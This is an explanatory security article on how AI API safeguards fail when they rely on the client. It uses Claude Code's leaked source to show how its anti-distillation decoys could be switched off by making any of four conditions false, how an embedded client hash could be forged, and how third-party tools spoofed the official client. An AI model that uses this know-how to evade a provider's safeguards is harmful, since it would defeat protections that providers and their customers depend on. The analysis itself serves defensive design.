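# Client-side controls and server-side enforcement in AI API safeguards

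## Where a safeguard can sit, and who can switch it off

Programs use an application programming interface, or API, to send requests to an AI model and receive its answers. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to their models this way. They add safeguards, including spending limits, filters against dangerous requests, checks on which software is calling, and measures against copying the model.

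The client is the software on the customer's side that builds and sends the request. Client-side controls are safeguards that run inside the client, or that work only if the client asks for them or identifies itself honestly. A user who can change or replace the client can switch them off. Under server-side enforcement, machines that the user does not control both make the decision and carry it out. The distinction is much older than AI, and most of the reasoning about it comes from general computer security. AI services add a long and variable route between the user and the model, and several parties own parts of that route.

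### From the laptop to the model and back

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is a useful example because Anthropic documents its traffic closely. When a developer asks it to fix a failing test, the client on the developer's laptop assembles a request containing the model's name, standing instructions for the model (the system prompt), the conversation so far, descriptions of the tools the model may call, and various optional settings. These named values, called request fields, travel either in the body of the message or in its headers, which are short labelled lines ahead of the body. According to Anthropic, Claude Code sends the full conversation with every request, and whenever the model uses tools, the client sends another request with the results. One instruction from the developer can therefore produce a long series of requests, all written by the client on the laptop.

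The client includes some information about itself in what it sends. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code gateway compatibility guide*, Claude Code starts the system prompt with a short attribution block containing the client's version and a fingerprint derived from the conversation. Anthropic's own server strips the block before processing. Headers identify the session and list the optional capabilities the client wants to use.

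The laptop also determines where the request goes. Environment variables, which are settings on the user's machine that a program reads when it starts, can direct Claude Code to a gateway or to a third-party platform (one that offers the model but isn't run by the model's developer, such as Amazon Bedrock). A gateway is a server between client and model that forwards requests and can read or change them. Organisations run gateways to keep sign-in, budgets and logs in one place. In the arrangement Anthropic describes, the gateway issues a credential to each developer and holds the organisation's credential with the model provider. It authenticates the developer, applies the organisation's access and budget rules, and forwards the request under the organisation's credential.

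A gateway limits what Claude Code and the model provider can each determine about the other side of the connection. Claude Code treats a gateway that uses Anthropic's request format as if it were the Claude API, and cannot determine where the request goes next. The provider usually receives many developers' traffic under one shared credential.

A gateway can also break optional capabilities by accident. Many of them consist of a header and a matching body field. If the gateway drops the header but forwards the field, the provider returns an error and somebody notices. If it drops both, the capability "turns off quietly", as Anthropic puts it. Anthropic therefore advises operators to pass unfamiliar headers and fields through unchanged, and to inspect the content without modifying it. The advice is about features, but a safeguard sent in a request field can fail silently in the same way.

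The provider's server checks the credential and the account's limits. Classifiers, which are separate models that flag or block some requests and answers, may then inspect the request. The model's answer streams back in pieces, and a classifier can still intervene while it does. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* documents that, from the Claude 4 models onwards, a response cut off by a streaming classifier ends with the stop reason "refusal". Otherwise the answer arrives in full. If it contains a tool call, such as one to rerun the test, the client executes that call on the laptop and the cycle repeats.

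The trust boundary is the line beyond which the provider no longer controls the software or the data. When requests go to Anthropic's own API, the boundary surrounds Anthropic's servers, and the laptop and any gateway are outside it. Third-party platforms differ in which company is the data processor. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Anthropic as the processor for its own API, Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry and one of two Google Cloud offerings. The cloud company is the processor for Amazon Bedrock and the other Google Cloud offering.

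| Place | Who controls it | What a safeguard can do there | Who can switch it off |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Client on the laptop | The developer, perhaps with an employer managing the machine | Warn, ask for confirmation, add a request field | Anyone able to change or replace the client |
| Gateway | The customer's organisation | Authenticate developers, restrict models, cap spending, keep logs | The organisation's administrators |
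| Servers in front of the model | The provider or the cloud platform | Check credentials and limits, block a request | The provider or the platform |
| Servers behind the model | The provider or the cloud platform | Stop or alter an answer | The provider or the platform |
| Account records | Whoever runs the service | Find patterns across many requests, suspend an account | Whoever runs the service |

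Whether a control counts as server-side depends on whom it is supposed to restrain, so the gateway's place in this table varies. It is server-side for a developer, who is bound by its rules and doesn't run it. For Anthropic, the same gateway is customer equipment, and the organisation that runs it can rewrite anything passing through.

A model's answers are one asset that providers want to protect, and they cross the trust boundary in normal use. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers do it openly with their own models to get a small, cheap model that behaves much like a large one. A competitor can do it without permission by buying API access, sending prompts in bulk and saving the answers as training data. Written-out reasoning is particularly useful for this because it contains the steps as well as the result. No single request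 needs to look unusual, and the provider cannot recall an answer after sending it. Several controls on AI APIs exist mainly to make distillation harder.

### Relying on the client, and relying on secrecy

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses maintained by the research organisation MITRE, includes an entry titled "Client-Side Enforcement of Server-Side Security" (*CWE-602*). It covers any product in which a server relies on the client to carry out a mechanism meant to protect the server. MITRE gives the example of a server that accepts two commands, one to log in and one to change the address on file. The official client sends the second only after the first has succeeded, and the server's programmers assumed that every client would do the same. An attacker who removes the login step from the client can change another person's address. Such mistakes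 still occur. In January 2026, the vulnerability database GCVE listed a prize-draw plugin that let the visitor's browser report to the server which prize the visitor had won.

MITRE recommends duplicating on the server every security check that the client performs. The client-side checks are still modestly useful. If the server receives input that a genuine client would have rejected, that may indicate an attack. The checks also give honest users quick feedback on their mistakes and save the server a little processing time.

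Developers put protection in the client partly because they expect nobody to look inside. Protection that depends on the adversary not knowing how it works is called security through obscurity. MITRE's *CWE-656*, revised in October 2026, describes such a mechanism as one that anyone who knows its algorithms or key data can defeat. Its examples include "hidden" form fields in web pages and cryptographic keys stored inside programs that users receive. According to MITRE, developers who do not believe that a user can reverse engineer a client are also more likely to choose client-side authentication. That belief is usually wrong. MITRE calls reverse engineering "a highly successful discipline" and considers it practical for a motivated adversary. After Claude Code's source code leaked in March 2026, people could read it without reverse engineering the client.

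The opposite rule dates from 1883, when the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers. The second, as given in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), is that the system must not need secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. In its modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle holds that a system's security should depend only on the choice of its keys, with everything else treated as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". A designer can follow the principle without publishing the design, as long as they assume that the opponent has read it.

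Kerckhoffs also wanted keys that people could change easily. Petitcolas concludes from the two requirements that any secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace. A provider can revoke a stolen credential in moments, but replacing a secret check inside a program on thousands of laptops requires a new release, which users can also take apart.

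In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder developed this thinking into eight design principles for computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The list is still taught, and Levchenko (2017) reproduces it in *CSE 127* for a university course. One of the principles, open design, comes directly from Kerckhoffs. It holds that a mechanism should depend on keys or passwords rather than on attackers not knowing how it works, so that outsiders can review it without endangering it. Saltzer and Schroeder also made the practical argument that secrecy is unrealistic for any widely distributed system, a category that now includes coding tools anyone can download.

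Complete mediation requires a check of authority on every access to every object. Designers therefore need a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and should be wary of letting a system reuse the result of an earlier check. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, counts complete mediation among the principles that "have failed to thrive", whereas least privilege and separation of privilege became staples of the profession.

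Fail-safe defaults mean that a system refuses access unless it finds a reason to permit it. Cryptosmith's review *Security Design Principles* compares this to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in. The argument for this default is that faults are easier to notice. A faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse people who should get in, and they complain. If the mechanism instead looks for grounds to refuse, a fault tends to let people through, and in normal use nobody may notice. Engineers today say a system "fails closed" if it refuses a request when a check is missing or broken, and "fails open" if it lets the request pass.

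Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged in a footnote that not everyone accepts open design. Some people used to military security agree that a mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance but would still keep the design secret, because secrecy increases the effort of breaking in and especially the risk of detection. MITRE similarly allows obscurity as "one small part of defense in depth". This argument is strong on the provider's side of the trust boundary, because someone who does not know what triggers a classifier has to experiment against the live service, under an account that the provider can watch. It is much weaker for a check inside the client, which an attacker can study offline for as long as necessary without the provider seeing.

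### Five questions for any control

Applied to an AI API, these principles come down to five questions.

1. Whom does the control protect, and against whom? The user, the user's employer, the provider and the public can each be the party in need of protection, and the first three can also be the party that a control has to restrain.
2. Who evaluates the condition? A server may make the final decision and still base it on a field that the client filled in. In that case the client has decided.
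3. What happens when the signal is missing? A field can disappear because an attacker removed it, because a gateway dropped it or because the client is an old version, and the server often cannot tell which.
4. Which routes does it cover? A check on the direct route does nothing for a request that reaches the same model through a cloud platform. Even reporting differs: Anthropic leaves Claude Code's error reports and telemetry off by default on Bedrock, Google's platform and Foundry.
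5. Does it survive publication of its design? If a careful reader of the source code could walk past the control, it was relying on obscurity.

Whether a spending control can sit in the client depends on whom it is for. Claude Code displays a running cost for the session. The client calculates this figure locally from standard list prices and the number of tokens, the small units of text by which providers charge, so Anthropic warns that it may differ from the bill. The display is adequate for developers who want to track their own costs, because a developer who altered the program to show zero would deceive nobody else.

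If the employer wants to limit each developer to $500 a month, a limit set on the developer's own machine is not enough, because the developer could change it. Anthropic's self-hosted product, Claude apps gateway, enforces the limit on the employer's server. According to Anthropic, the gateway checks a database for the developer's cap and spending to date on every request to the model, and refuses the request if the developer is over the cap. Claude Code still shows warnings past 75% and 95% of the cap, using figures from the gateway, but hiding the warnings would not delay the refusal. Stopping a response early does not avoid the limit either, since the gateway charges an estimated amount for the text it has already sent. The developer also cannot use the credential from the gateway to go directly to the provider, because the provider does not accept it. Anthropic publishes all of these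 details, and knowing them does not help a developer get around the cap.

The cap has a weak point, because the gateway lets a request through and logs a warning if the database does not reply within two seconds. Administrators can choose to have it refuse the request instead. Anthropic presents this as a trade-off between keeping the service running through a database failure and guaranteeing that all spending is metered. Letting requests through seems a reasonable default for a budget, where an outage costs the employer some money, but it would be much harder to defend for a filter against dangerous requests.

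OpenAI offers its API customers both sorts of control. *Spend limits* describes an alert, which sends a notification while traffic continues, and a hard limit, which makes the server refuse requests. The hard limit takes effect after a short delay, so spending can run slightly over. Both controls protect the customer, so the customer's administrators can raise or remove them. OpenAI also sets a separate monthly usage limit for each organisation, and a customer who reaches it has to ask OpenAI for an increase.

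## A safeguard that the client has to request

On 30 March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code to npm, a public registry for JavaScript software. Companies that keep their source code private usually run it through a bundler before release, which makes it barely readable. But this release included a source map, a file that translates the bundled code back into the original. Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain startup, noticed the file and published the decoded code on X. According to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, the code ran to more than 512,000 lines in 1,900 files. Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies. A spokesperson called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach".

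Fortune (2026) reported that an earlier accident, in February 2025, had exposed the original code of an early version of Claude Code, including how the tool connected to Anthropic's internal systems. Anyone relying on this client's code staying secret would therefore have been let down twice in about thirteen months. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) said the second leak would give competitors "a free engineering education" in building coding agents. Two of those competitors, Google and OpenAI, had already published the source code of their own command-line tools, Gemini CLI and Codex.

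Readers' first finds included a request field that let Claude Code ask Anthropic's server to add decoy tools, which were meant to spoil recorded traffic as training data. The programmer Alex Kim described the field on 31 March in *The Claude Code Source Leak* (2026). *The Real Cost of AI Engineering* quotes a comment beside the code that calls the field an "opt-in for 1P CLI only". "1P" means first party, or Anthropic's own service, and "CLI" means command-line interface.

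### How decoys could spoil a copied model

Each tool definition in a Claude Code request has a name, a description and a list of inputs, and the model responds by calling the tool it needs. A distiller saves many of these exchanges and trains another model, the student, to make the same calls in the same situations.

If some of the recorded calls are to tools that do not exist, the student learns to make those calls too. For example, the recordings might contain many calls to an invented tool that finds who last edited a function. The copier's own product has no such tool, so each call from the student produces an error and wastes a step. Locoremind's *Claude Code's Anti-Distillation System* (2026) adds that a copier who did not know about the defence would struggle to debug these failures.

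The leak did not include the server's code, and readers disagreed about where the decoys would appear. Kim describes invented definitions that the server slips into the system prompt, while *The Real Cost of AI Engineering* describes invented tool calls in the responses. The location greatly affects whether the defence can work, because a copier records traffic at the client's end, and the request leaves the client before the server adds anything to it. The copier would never record an invented definition that stayed in the prompt, so the decoys can do damage only if they change what the model sends back.

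Honest users would also receive those altered answers, and their clients don't have those tools either. Anthropic would need decoy calls to be common enough to spoil a training set, but rare or harmless enough that paying customers could still work. The client's code doesn't show how the server would do this.

Locoremind correctly argues that nobody could filter out the decoys by analysing the client's code, because the server generates them. But the copier's own requests list the genuine tools, so the copier already has much of what it needs to recognise the decoys.

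### Four conditions

Claude Code adds the field only if four conditions all hold.

The build flag is a switch that Anthropic sets when it turns the source code into a finished program. According to *Claude Code's Defense in Depth*, an analysis from the same website as *The Real Cost of AI Engineering*, the build tool replaces each flag with "true" or "false" and deletes the code that depends on a "false" flag. The source map also exposed code that is deleted this way, including features that only Anthropic's employees receive. Finding the decoy code in the leaked files therefore does not prove that it was in the program on users' laptops.

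The entry point is how Claude Code was started. A person can start it from the command line, or another program can run it through a software development kit (SDK). Only the command line qualifies. The client reads the entry point from an environment variable on the user's machine.

The provider condition requires requests to go to Anthropic's own service. The user or their employer chooses the route, and the client checks that choice. According to Kim, third-party platforms never meet the condition, but Locoremind lists Microsoft Foundry as an exception. Kim also found that the function that implements this condition checks a compatibility setting on the user's machine, so it contains two tests.

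The remote flag is a switch in GrowthBook, a service for turning features on and off without a new release. Anthropic sets the flag centrally, but the client reads a saved copy, which may be out of date, judging by the name of the function that reads it. If there is no saved value, the client treats the flag as "false".

| Condition | Who sets it | Where the test runs | Who can make it false |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
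| Build flag is on | Anthropic | Anthropic's build system | Anthropic, or anyone who runs different software |
| Started from the command line | The user, or the program that starts Claude Code | The client | The user |
| Requests go to Anthropic's own service | The user or employer | The client | The user or employer |
| Remote flag is on | Anthropic | The client, from a saved copy | Anthropic, or whoever controls the client |

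The client requests decoys only when all four conditions are true. A single false value turns the protection off, and the user can supply one without touching anything Anthropic owns. Even when all four are true, the field still has to reach the server, and a copier who runs a gateway between the client and the server decides whether it does.

An example with invented figures shows how quickly coverage shrinks. Suppose Anthropic's models receive 100,000 coding requests in an hour, and 90% of them, or 90,000, come from a build with the flag on. If 70% of those come from the command line, 63,000 remain, and if 80% of these go to Anthropic's own service, 50,400 remain. If Anthropic has turned on the remote flag for half of those, the client requests decoys for 25,200. That is about a quarter of the traffic, even though each condition held for at least half of the requests that met the earlier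 ones.

Suppose 10,000 of the original requests came from a copier whose traffic looked like everyone else's. At first, 2,520 of them include a request for decoys. The copier then learns about the conditions and makes one of them false, so none do. The other customers still make 22,680 requests for decoys, so overall coverage falls only from 25.2% to 22.7%. An engineer watching the overall figure might think the defence was nearly intact, even though every remaining decoy would go to a customer who wasn't copying anything.

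In the example, the copier starts out like everyone else, which is a generous assumption. Somebody who collects training data in bulk has little reason to use an interactive tool, and may use their own scripts or another company's client from the beginning. Summarizer's *Anti-Distillation Mechanisms*, a collection of comments from the technology forum Hacker News, includes a reader's comment making this point about OpenCode, an independent coding tool whose requests would never have carried the field.

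Copiers also adapt quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign of more than 13 million exchanges that the company attributed to the Chinese AI company MiniMax. The campaign targeted agentic coding and tool use, the kind of data that decoy tools are meant to spoil. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. An operation that can redirect its traffic that quickly could presumably change a client setting.

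### An hour of reading, and what it leaves out

Kim estimated that a determined distiller with the leaked code would need only about an hour to learn how to avoid these measures, and concluded that Anthropic's real protection was "probably legal, not technical". The time estimate is hard to dispute, because the conditions fit in a dozen lines and the workarounds use options the customer already has.

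The copier might not have needed the leak. Distillers record API traffic, and the client sends this field in the request body under the name "anti_distillation". Wherever Anthropic had turned the feature on, anyone recording complete requests from an official client would have logged that name.

*Claude Code's Defense in Depth* judges the same code more favourably. It argues that the client only supplies auxiliary signals and the server makes the decisions, so Anthropic could keep changing its checks even after someone had fully reverse engineered the client. For decoys, this is a guess about a server that no outsider has seen, and the term "opt-in" in the code comment suggests otherwise. The guess could still be right, because the server might add decoys unasked for accounts that look suspicious, or treat a missing field as a warning sign if Anthropic knows it had turned on the remote flag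 for that user. Anthropic also has detection methods that don't depend on this field, since it attributed the MiniMax campaign using request metadata and infrastructure indicators. Kim's hour is therefore only the time needed to avoid one field, and a copier who avoided it could still lose the account.

It is also unclear whether decoys were ever widely active. Locoremind says the feature does nothing in the public version because a file in the code it examined sets every build flag to "false". But that file is a stub, a stand-in for a missing component, and someone may have added it after the leak to get the code to run. Locoremind also refers to a "public open-source build", but Claude Code is not open source, which makes it more likely that Locoremind examined a rebuilt copy. I put little weight on this evidence.

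*Inside Claude Code* notes that several unreleased features are controlled by flags that are "false" in the published program, but it doesn't include the decoys among them. One Hacker News commenter asked whether anybody had seen fake tool calls from a freely available model advertised as distilled from Claude. No one in the collected comments reported any.

Other readers doubted that the idea could work. One argued that decoys only help while nobody knows about them, so the leak had destroyed their value. Another expected copiers to remove them with simple pattern matching. A third was puzzled by the billing, since invented definitions in the prompt would use up tokens. Anthropic would have to either leave those tokens out of the reported count or charge for them, in which case a customer who counted tokens would find that the bill didn't match the request.

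The strongest complaint was that a customer whom Anthropic mistook for a copier would receive worse answers without being told why. Summarizer quotes a reader who saw "no way for the end user to distinguish" sabotage from an ordinary bad answer. An honest customer can appeal against a refusal, but is unlikely to appeal against a decoy that they take for a model error. However, the leaked conditions do not test for suspicious behaviour. As written, they would trigger a request for decoys for every user who met them.

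### What has happened since March

Anthropic's later accounts of its defences concentrate on other methods. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. Xu Chao's (许超, 2026) detailed report on that announcement, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, lists limits on access to the model's reasoning, classifiers that block attempts to extract it, and rising costs and bans for accounts that keep trying. The list does not include decoy tools. Anthropic may have dropped them, may never have used them at scale, or may prefer not to discuss them.

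Anthropic did abandon another signal that depended on the client. In mid-2026, a developer found that Claude Code was quietly marking some user requests sent through a proxy or gateway. When a user had redirected requests this way, the client checked whether the machine used a Chinese time zone and whether the proxy's address matched a built-in list, which included Chinese AI labs and account resellers, then encoded the results in the system prompt. According to the security company Malwarebytes, an Anthropic engineer reportedly called the marker "an experiment we launched in March", intended to prevent unauthorised resale and distillation. The engineer, Thariq Shihipar, also said that the team had since deployed stronger measures and had been planning to remove the marker for some time, as Tu Min (屠敏, 2026) reports in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*. Anthropic removed it in the 1 July release.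 The marker was separate from the decoys, so its removal doesn't show what happened to them.

### Summaries in place of the model's working text

The leaked code contained a second measure against distillation. When Claude works on a task, it writes short passages between tool calls, for instance to explain what a search found and which file it will open next. The programmers called this connector text. It is useful to anyone trying to copy the model because it links each action to its reason.

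Under connector-text summarisation, the server withholds the connector text, writes a summary of it and sends the client the summary with a cryptographic signature. When the client returns the signed summary with its next request, the server restores the original text so that Claude can continue from it. Anyone recording the traffic gets only the summaries.

Summarising text on the server is a stronger safeguard than adding decoys, because a copier can try to filter false material out of a recording but cannot use filtering to recover sentences that never left the server. The server has to collect a passage before summarising it, which delays the answer and uses computing capacity. The code comment describes the feature as a proof of concept, restricted to Anthropic's employees while the company measured the delay and the load. In Kim's reading, outside users would not have encountered it.

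In the leaked version, though, the client still had to request summaries. It did this by sending a header if the user was an employee, the provider qualified, and either a local setting or a remote flag was on. If Anthropic had released the feature to customers in that form, and the server had relied on the header, a client that left it out would have received the full text. In both designs, the server applied the protection, but the client controlled whether it did.

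Locoremind describes another output format, labelled "distillation-resistant" in a code comment. It replaces the details of tool calls with running totals, such as "Searched 1 pattern, read 2 files, ran 1 command", and omits the model's reasoning. The client does this itself after receiving the full answer, so the format can hide details from someone who sees only the final output, such as a customer of a service built on Claude Code, but not from whoever controls the machine running Claude Code.

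Some readers may have mistaken ordinary cost-cutting for a defence. *The Real Cost of AI Engineering* counts a more compact format for tool calls as another layer of protection against copying, but the comment it quotes mentions a saving of about 4.5% in output tokens and a header for separating the groups in an experiment.

### How fields disappear without an attacker

A missing decoy field does not prove that someone removed it from the request. Anthropic's gateway guide, the source of the warning that capabilities can turn off quietly, describes several innocent reasons a field might be missing.

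A gateway that forwards only the headers and fields its operator has seen before will strip any new ones that the next release of Claude Code introduces. When a developer signs in through Anthropic's own Claude apps gateway, Claude Code sends a smaller set of capability headers, because the gateway may pass requests to a cloud platform that rejects the others. Claude Code also drops certain capabilities if a server rejects their header values by name. It repeats the request without the rejected value and omits that value for the rest of the conversation, or in some cases until the program exits.

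The guide also documents a compatibility setting for gateways that cannot handle pre-release features. When a developer turns it on, Claude Code stops sending a range of pre-release headers and their body fields. Kim found this setting in the decoy check. An administrator who used it to stop an unrelated error message would also have disabled the request for decoys, probably without knowing that decoys existed.

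Having the client request a feature works well for ordinary features, because customers want them and will usually notice their absence. For example, prompt caching lets the server reuse work on text it has already processed, at a lower price. If a gateway strips the markers that request caching, no error appears, but the customer pays the uncached price for the whole conversation on every turn and eventually notices the higher bill. Decoys, however, can disappear without raising the customer's bill or giving them any other reason to complain.

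Anthropic has exempted at least one safeguard from the compatibility setting. In auto mode, Claude Code can act without asking the user to approve each step, and a classifier on the server can review its actions. The compatibility setting leaves the request for that review in place. Users have to change a separate setting to turn off the review, so they don't lose it by accident. Leaving that choice to users is reasonable because the review protects their own files and systems.

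### An opt-in protection that fails open

Decoys are meant to protect Anthropic by restraining the customer. If they are opt-in, the customer has to request them, and the customer has the least reason to do so. When the request is missing for any reason, the server returns a normal answer. This is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

The remote flag doesn't fix the fault, even though Anthropic controls it, because turning it on only allows a cooperative client to request the feature. The flag does let Anthropic quickly switch the feature off for everyone, which is useful if decoys start breaking customers' work. But for a safeguard, being able to turn it on reliably matters more.

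Refusing every request that lacks the field would not help much. It would shut out old versions of Claude Code, customers behind strict gateways and everyone who uses the API with different software. If every accepted request had to contain the field, it would no longer distinguish one request from another, so Anthropic could apply the protection by default.

Enabling protections by default on the server would close the gap, but this suits some protections better than others. Summaries could go to every customer, though they would add some delay and use computing capacity. Decoys are harder to apply to everyone, because many API customers define their own tools, and an invented call could break a program that Anthropic has never seen. That may be why the programmers limited decoys to the command-line version of Claude Code, where Anthropic writes both the client and most of the tool list.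 To keep that restriction without relying on the field, the server would need another way to verify that a request came from Claude Code.

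## Checking which software is calling

Price gives a provider a more pressing reason than decoy tools to recognise its own client. Developers can pay for Claude by the token through the API, or pay a flat monthly fee and use it through Claude Code. Anthropic's Max subscription costs $200 a month, and VentureBeat quotes a programmer who said it was easy to use more than $1,000 worth of tokens in a month of Claude Code. By that estimate, the same requests would cost at least five times as much through the API.

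Anthropic's server already limits how much each subscriber can use. Anthropic's gateway guide describes response headers that report usage against the plan's limits, and an error for subscribers who reach one. But a flat fee may only be profitable if most subscribers stay well below their limits, and those who run a coding agent all night are less likely to do so. A subscriber's choice of client is at best a rough indicator of such heavy use, since Claude Code can also run long unattended loops.

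Recognising the client helps engineers trace a fault to a particular release. It also helps detect abuse, because Anthropic can predict what genuine Claude Code traffic looks like and investigate traffic that only partly resembles it.

### The dispute over third-party coding tools

OpenCode, the independent coding tool, let people use their Claude subscriptions outside Claude Code. According to VentureBeat, it sent headers that made Anthropic's server treat its requests as coming from the official client. Anthropic blocked this in January 2026. Thariq Shihipar, the engineer who later explained the hidden marker, said the company had "tightened our safeguards against spoofing the Claude Code harness". A harness is the software that runs a model through a task.

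Shihipar's main reason was that unauthorised harnesses cause bugs and unusual traffic that Anthropic cannot diagnose, and users then blame the model. Many developers thought the real reason was money. They compared the subscription to an all-you-can-eat buffet where the official client limits how fast people eat and third-party tools remove that limit.

The money explanation fits the outcome better. Anthropic still allowed other companies' tools to use the metered API, where they could cause the same bugs and confusion about whom to blame. Support costs may have mattered too, since a flat fee leaves less money to cover them.

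Subscribers also had a reasonable complaint, since they had paid for an allowance and wanted to use it in the program they preferred. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the block "very customer hostile". Another developer thought Anthropic had been gentle, because it showed most people a polite message when it could have closed their accounts or billed them at API prices. However, Shihipar acknowledged that abuse filters had automatically banned some users by mistake, and Anthropic began reversing those bans.

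OpenCode responded with its own $200 subscription, which reportedly sent traffic through an enterprise API gateway. Its creator, Dax Raad, also announced that subscribers to OpenAI's Codex would be able to use their subscriptions inside OpenCode. In March, Anthropic threatened OpenCode with legal action, and OpenCode removed its built-in Claude sign-in. About ten days later, the source leak showed how Claude Code tried to prove its identity.

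### A hash written below the JavaScript

Most of Claude Code is JavaScript, which runs inside another program called Bun. Bun is largely native code, meaning instructions compiled for the processor, which are much harder to read. In the leaked version, the JavaScript puts a placeholder of five zeros into the request. Just before sending the request, Bun's native networking code overwrites the zeros with a hash, a short value calculated from other data. The hash is as long as the placeholder, so the stated size of the message stays correct. Anthropic's server can then check the hash.

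The source map covered only the JavaScript, so readers could see the placeholder but not the calculation. Moving the calculation into native code made it harder to find, but customers still received it with the program.

A simple formula shows the limit of any such scheme. Let *m* be the message, *k* a key stored inside the program, and *F* the calculation that produces the tag *t*:

*t* = *F*(*k*, *m*)

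The server also has *F* and *k*, so it repeats the calculation and accepts the message if the two tags match. But everyone who has downloaded the program has *F* and *k* too. Someone who extracts them can write a different message, *m*′, and calculate its tag, *F*(*k*, *m*′), and the server will accept that message as well. A better hash function doesn't help, because the forger uses the function as the genuine client does and doesn't need to break it.

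Giving each installation its own key would let the provider cancel one key without affecting other customers. The customer would still have the key, though, and could use it with other software. An API credential can also be used with other software, but that does no harm because the credential only needs to identify the account, whereas the hash is supposed to identify the software.

The tag's short length matters less. If its five characters are hexadecimal digits, there are about a million (16⁵) possible values. Guessing the right one for a single message would take roughly half a million attempts on average, and Anthropic could see every attempt.

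The leaked scheme also worked only if Anthropic had turned on a build flag. Anthropic could switch off the surrounding header remotely, and users could switch it off with a local setting. If somebody rebuilt the JavaScript and ran it outside Anthropic's version of Bun, the five zeros would reach the server unchanged. The leak doesn't show whether the server would reject such a request or only log it, though a code comment about the server tolerating unfamiliar fields suggests that it was fairly lenient.

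### Keys that stay in the hardware

Attestation is evidence sent to a server about which software or device is making a request. The leaked hash is a weak form of attestation. Stronger forms keep a key in hardware designed not to reveal it, even to the device's owner.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, set out a general model in RFC 9334 (2023). A device, the "attester", produces evidence about its own state. A "verifier" compares this evidence with reference values, such as the hashes of approved software, and uses the manufacturer's endorsements to decide whether the device's keys are genuine. The service that received the request, the "relying party", uses the verifier's result to decide whether to accept the request. Separating the verifier from the relying party lets a phone maker judge whether an app is genuine without deciding what the app's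 users may do.

Apple's App Attest service applies this model to apps on its devices.

1. The app asks the device to create a pair of keys. The private key stays inside the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor.
2. The developer's server sends the app a random value that it will use only once, called a challenge.
3. The device asks Apple to certify the new key. Apple's certificate ties the public key to that particular app and to the challenge.
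4. The server checks that the certificate comes from Apple, names the right app and contains the right challenge. It then stores the public key.
5. For later requests, the device signs a hash of the request with the private key. The server checks the signature with the public key, and checks that a counter has gone up, so that nobody can reuse an old signature.

The device instead calculates a signature, *s* = *Sign*(*private key*, *m*), and the server checks it with the public key, which cannot produce signatures. An attacker who copies the app or steals the server's list of public keys therefore doesn't gain the ability to sign. Apple publishes the procedure, but reading it doesn't reveal the private key.

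Google's Play Integrity API, for Android, provides a verdict instead of the certified key that Apple provides. The app hashes the request, asks Google Play for a token tied to that hash, and sends the token to its own server. The server has Google decode the token, then compares the hash with the request it received. The decoded token also shows whether the app matches a version distributed by Google Play, whether the device passed Google's checks, and whether the user's account obtained the app from Google Play. The device result has several levels, and the strictest requires hardware-backed evidence. The developer decides which level to require and how to handle devices that don't meet it.

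| Check | Where the secret is | What a valid answer supports | What remains unknown |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| API credential | With the customer | The request belongs to this account | The software and the purpose |
| Hash with a key inside the client | In every copy of the client | The sender has the client, or its key | Which software is running, and the purpose |
| App Attest | In the device's security processor | A genuine copy of the app signed the request | Who is operating the app, and why |
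| Play Integrity | With Google, and at stricter levels also in the device | Google recognises the app and accepts the device | Who is operating the app, and why |

Hardware makes imitation harder, because an attacker who extracts a key from one phone has only that phone's key. However, these services rely on the operating system to report correctly which app is making the request, so an attacker who has compromised the operating system may be able to defeat the check. The services also block some honest users, including those who have installed a different version of Android.

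Claude Code is harder to verify than a phone app, partly because it also runs on Linux servers, where neither App Attest nor Play Integrity is available. Many computers have a security chip that can provide evidence of how the machine started, but that reveals little about one command-line program when the owner can inspect and change the machine's memory. Also, if a company's gateway changes even one character of a signed request, the signature no longer matches, and the server cannot distinguish the change from an attack.

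Even perfect attestation would verify only the software. Someone could give an unmodified copy of Claude Code thousands of tasks and save the answers to train a competing model, and every request would pass the check. VentureBeat describes a similar case in which staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, reportedly used Claude through the code editor Cursor to speed up their own development. The software was legitimate, but Anthropic objected to the customer. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit using Claude to build a competing product, so xAI's access ended.

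### Recording a signal and enforcing it

The attribution block shows how Anthropic uses client identity today. It puts the client's version and a fingerprint at the start of the system prompt. The leaked hash was apparently sent in the same block, since the same local setting turned off both. Anthropic does not say how it calculates the current fingerprint or whether its server verifies it.

For most requests, the block is optional. Anthropic and the cloud platforms use it to attribute traffic, but Anthropic documents a setting that omits it, and recommends that setting to companies whose gateways have to rearrange the system prompt. According to the guide, the setting is meant to avoid gateway and caching problems and is not a privacy control, because on a direct connection Anthropic receives the whole request anyway. A server that accepts requests without the block is using it as a record,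 so when the block is missing, Anthropic loses some information but the customer still gets an answer.

The exception is auto mode, in which a classifier reviews Claude Code's actions. Requests to the classifier omit the rest of Claude Code's system prompt, so the attribution block is the only part of the request body that identifies them as Claude Code traffic. Before version 2.1.229, turning off the block also removed it from these requests. If the API then refused them as unidentified, actions that needed the classifier's review could not go ahead.

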